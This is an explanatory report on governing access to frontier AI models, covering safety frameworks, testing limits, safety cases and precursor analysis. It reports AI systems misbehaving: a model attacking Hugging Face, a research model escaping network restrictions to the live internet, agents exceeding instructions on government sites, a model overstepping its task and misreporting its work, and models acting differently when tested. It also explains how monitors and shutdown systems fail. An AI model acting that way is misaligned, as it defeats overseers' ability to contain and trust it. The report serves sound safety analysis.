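A company that can see how people use its model is in a good position to spot misuse, but its access decisions would be fairer if applicants could challenge them. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but its terms mention no independent appeal, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees violations. OpenAI gives unsuccessful biodefence applicants no detailed feedback. By contrast, a driverless-car company in California can demand a prompt hearing when the state restricts its permit. With a similar right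 for AI users, a developer could still suspend a dangerous account immediately, and a wrongly suspended hospital would have a way to regain access.

### Privacy and monitoring

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance of their work in exchange for access to models without the usual filters. Anthropic requires data retention by default so that it can look for misuse. A security team's stored conversations may include unpatched flaws, network plans and passwords found during a test, which a thief could use to attack the team's systems.

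Without retained data, however, the developer would have to rely almost entirely on credentials. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models, and is preparing a system that will let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Customer-controlled storage seems better, provided that Anthropic's reviewers can still examine a flagged session, because an exemption protects secrets but removes much of the evidence that could reveal a member's misuse or clear a member wrongly suspected of it.

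### Stolen and shared accounts

An identity check shows who applied, but someone else may use the account later, so Anthropic requires members to protect their logins. Until 15 December 2026, Defense members may use API keys, the passwords that software uses to call a model, if they replace them at least every seven days. A thief who stole such a key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average, long enough to search for flaws. After 15 December, Anthropic will ban these keys and require logins that resist phishing, such as physical security keys. OpenAI has required comparable protection for its most permissive models since June.

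These measures don't stop a member from lending an unlocked laptop to a friend. On Anthropic's Team plans, cyber access also applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. The higher tiers require named teams, background checks and managed devices, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement to confirm some of these.

The developer has to catch the rest through monitoring, and a member's record of use would be valuable for this even if it never led to wider access. If a hospital's security team has spent months checking its own servers and its account is suddenly used to write exploits for banking software, the developer should suspend the account until it has confirmed who is using it.

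## Frontier safety frameworks: deciding before any harm is seen

A developer that monitors its verified users can usually limit damage by suspending an account when something looks wrong, but some harms would be too large for this to be enough. If a model could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, its developer has to decide who may use it before any such harm has been recorded. AI companies make these decisions under frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies that tie access to what a model can do and how it behaves in tests.

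The rule that the online shop used for refunds, n > 3L/b, shows the difficulty. Suppose a wider access grant brings a benefit of $2 per use, and the worst failure would cost $10 billion:

n > 3 × $10,000,000,000 / $2 = 15 billion clean uses

A popular chatbot might answer that many requests within weeks, but most would be for things like recipes and would provide no evidence about the dangerous ones. If a million requests a day involved the dangerous capability, building the record would take 41 years.

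A disaster could also happen before there is enough evidence that the system is safe. At these prices, the grant breaks even if one use in 5 billion causes a disaster, and a system with exactly that failure rate has a 95% chance of causing at least one within 15 billion uses. A system ten times safer would be well worth using, but it would still have a 26% chance of causing a disaster during the 15 billion uses needed to show that it was safe enough.

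Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort losses of control over AI by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. A "strict" loss, such as one that ends in human extinction, is permanent. An outcome record is a good guide to deviations. Using one to learn about bounded losses would mean accepting great damage first, and after a strict loss it would be too late to use the record.

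### The limits of testing

A company could try to collect the 15 billion uses in tests, where failures hurt nobody. Engineers considered this problem long before modern AI, because safety rules for civil aircraft required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect running proves about software. For an observer who starts with no view of the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

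t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

Fixing the faults that testing reveals improves reliability less and less, because common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare and hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after the 40th fault was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was about 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and so can retraining an AI model.

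A good track record with earlier products adds some confidence. But if ten products built the same way all met the requirement, an observer who had no prior view should still give the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of not meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even combining several kinds of evidence couldn't establish such low failure rates for complex software.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a million copies of a model at once and reach a billion hours in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test setup and the marking software can be trusted. This doubt is serious for AI because some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them, and a billion simulated hours would repeat any mistake in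 the simulation.

They also rejected the idea of one numerical limit for all software, because a small program that shuts down a reactor is much easier to check than an air traffic control system. When nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, they see three choices: use it with limited confidence, don't use it, or openly set a weaker requirement. They consider the last a political decision about acceptable risk. AI companies and governments would be more honest if they treated the release of a very capable model as that kind of decision instead of presenting passing a set of tests as proof of safety.

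### Capability thresholds

Frontier safety frameworks base decisions on what a model can do, which avoids the need to estimate a tiny failure rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of several dangerous abilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

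These thresholds resemble fixed tiers, but a model's tier depends on test results rather than its purpose or training compute. The law adds separate duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that California or EU law defines as high-risk. The EU's definition starts with the 10²⁵ compute threshold.

A capability test needs far fewer trials than a safety test, because a model that completes an attack once has shown that it can. A failure is less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. Companies' policies therefore commonly include efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator.

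The companies have sometimes restricted a model because they couldn't rule out a capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical hacking skills in its forthcoming Astra model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every session in which the model used tools. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. These changes were only partly precautionary, because an OpenAI model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

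Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capabilities. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. One of the policy's current thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research, whether the speed-up is observed or expected. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models.

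A threshold limits risk only if the company is willing to act on it. METR's comparison, which covers older versions of the policies, also found commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared before the safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the company will do when a test finds dangerous abilities.

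Capability is also only part of risk, which safety engineers usually define by the probability and severity of harm. A model with Critical hacking skills might do far less damage in a sealed laboratory than a weaker model with access to a bank's payment system. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that safety practices for frontier AI often don't match established risk management and may undermine it.

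For this reason, Stix and colleagues would set limits on a model's surroundings without waiting for better tests. Before deployment, a company would check whether the setting is high-stakes, whether the model needs each tool, and what the worst use of that tool would be. It would then grant the fewest permissions that allow the task. An agent that summarises a hospital's records, for example, needs to read them but not to change them or send emails. A company can take this approach even when nobody can estimate how often the agent would misbehave. Its weakness is that companies face commercial pressure to grant more permissions, because most of the value of a capable agent comes from letting it do more.

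### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company cited the model's behaviour in tests, not its capability. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on how it reported its work to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond a request without checking back for further directions. The public had not used the model, so OpenAI based its decision entirely on precursors of harm.

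Tests suit this kind of fault because it is fairly common. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 30 of 1,000 test tasks. The true rate on similar tasks is then very likely between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to justify holding the model back. If it overstepped in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 3,000 incidents a day for a model that handles a million tasks daily. The same tests can therefore provide good evidence for refusing access but only weak evidence for granting it.

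Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard the model missed, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, improved enough to pass or faced a different standard. Publishing both models' failure rates on the same tests would settle this.

### Safety cases and the September pause

Before it continues a large training run, OpenAI also wants written safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those that California requires from driverless-car companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about one context of use, so a case for training a model wouldn't automatically justify releasing it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that AI companies will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power,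 because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that people can check. For a training run, the broad claim might be that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. The narrower claims might be that the model can't reach the internet, that monitoring would detect it if it did, and that staff would then stop the run in time.

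On 20 September 2026, a claim of this kind turned out to be false at OpenAI. A research model was supposed to use a stored copy of the web for a training task, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and tested the system further.

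Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face. This time there was no known harm to the public. OpenAI was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites, but those cases didn't appear to have exposed any nonpublic information.

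Stopping was sensible, since other runs probably relied on the same restrictions. Because the assumption was written down, staff knew which part of the argument had failed and what they had to repair. However, a safety case can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. The people who write one also usually want the project to continue, so someone without a stake in the run should look for gaps.

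The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules now in force. Frontier training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself judged whether that condition was met.

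### How much evidence to require

Governments face the same problem with less information than the companies. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out useless or harmful, but one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected when a danger arrives suddenly.

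In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argue that policy should follow evidence and help produce it. They would encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who look for flaws. Governments that restrict AI on speculation may choose the wrong restrictions and give up real benefits. Better evidence would also show how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, which was the main question in the dispute over Fable 5.

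Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study and favours the companies that hold most of the data. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They think the first aim of regulation should be to make companies produce and share information about risks.

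Both groups therefore want many of the same measures. They differ mainly over what a government should do in the meantime, which depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that delaying a model by two months would cost $200 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the danger is real. The delay is worthwhile on average if the chance of disaster is above about 2%. A government that waited until it was 95% sure of the danger would be acting as if an unnecessary delay cost 19 times as much as the disaster.

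This supports Casper and colleagues for severe harms, but it also lets anyone justify a restriction by imagining a large enough disaster, and nobody can check a 2% estimate when there is no record to compare it with. A reasonable compromise would be to accept weak evidence for a short restriction and require stronger evidence each time the government extends it. The government would also have to say what it fears and what would change its mind. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted almost three weeks without meeting that last condition.

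In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. Resilience lowers L, the worst loss in the formula. If faster software repairs and offline backups cut that loss from $10 billion to $1 billion, the number of clean uses required falls from 15 billion to 1.5 billion. These measures also protect against models that no regulator controls, including ones that criminals have copied.

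Governments should probably invest in resilience whatever they decide about access, because it is useful even if the feared model never appears. But it can't replace access decisions in the near term. Hospitals may need years to replace old computers, while a new model can reach millions of people in a day. Resilience also helps least with irreversible harms.

### From near miss to probability

Regulators can use precursors instead of waiting for a disaster or relying on speculation, and the nuclear industry has the most developed method for doing this. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power, and the operators recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence destroyed a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

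The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since 1979 run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn from such events. Its analysts take what went wrong as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose a valve has stuck open. Operators fail to close a backup valve 1 time in 20, and the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 50:

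1 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000

The near miss therefore had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage. The commission classes an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten through most of the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. Nothing had leaked into the surroundings, but analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

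Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen, even when none have occurred. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333 reactor-years. If the probabilities for the decade's precursors add up to 0.02, the estimated rate is 0.02 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 50,000. This is a central estimate, not an upper limit, and its accuracy depends on the model of the plant.

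The September incident at OpenAI has the right form for such an analysis. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports how the safeguards performed:

| Safeguard | What happened | What an analyst would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions | Failed | How often a model that looks for a gap finds one |
| Monitoring | Flagged the breach in 15 minutes | What share of breaches it misses |
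| Automatic shutdown | Failed | How often it fails when triggered |
| Staff intervention | The run continued for another two and a half hours | What a model could do in that time |

Nobody has published the figures for the last column. Nuclear plants have comparable figures for most parts because they test pumps and valves regularly and share the results. Plant designs also change little over decades, while an AI company may replace both the model and its safeguards within months.

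AI safeguards are also less likely than pumps to fail independently, because a model that is trying to finish a task may look for a way past each barrier. Even without such a search, the hardest cases tend to defeat several safeguards at once. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem when separate teams wrote different versions of a program as backups for each other. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of breaches. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1 breach in 10,000. But if all the misses fall among the hardest tenth of breaches, where each monitor misses 10%, both will miss 1 in 1,000. An analyst who multiplied the average miss rates would underestimate how often both monitors fail by a factor of ten.

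The record of near misses is also thin. American nuclear plants must report certain safety events by law, and the regulator knows how long each reactor has run. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary scheme, launched in September 2026 with six reports covering the previous six months. The scheme is useful to researchers, but they can't calculate a rate from six reports without knowing how many training runs and sessions those reports were drawn from. Other companies may also be reluctant to copy it if each disclosure brings bad publicity and their rivals disclose nothing.

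AI companies could supply some of the missing numbers now by testing each safeguard separately. If OpenAI triggered its shutdown system 3,000 times in drills and it worked every time, the failure rate in similar conditions would be below 0.1%. OpenAI has already tried something like this for monitoring. It replayed a small set of sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. With many more sessions, and tests of several safeguards together, analysts could estimate how close each near miss came to serious harm. A regulator could then require a pause above a set probability, instead of leaving the company to decide after each incident.

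The method would work less well for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who failed to get help from a model would have no reason to report the failure, and the next one might try something different. Developers can grade jailbreaks by severity, as the scale that followed the Fable 5 dispute does, but to calculate the probability of mass harm they would also need to know how many people want to cause it, how many could carry out the remaining steps, and how often the police would stop them.
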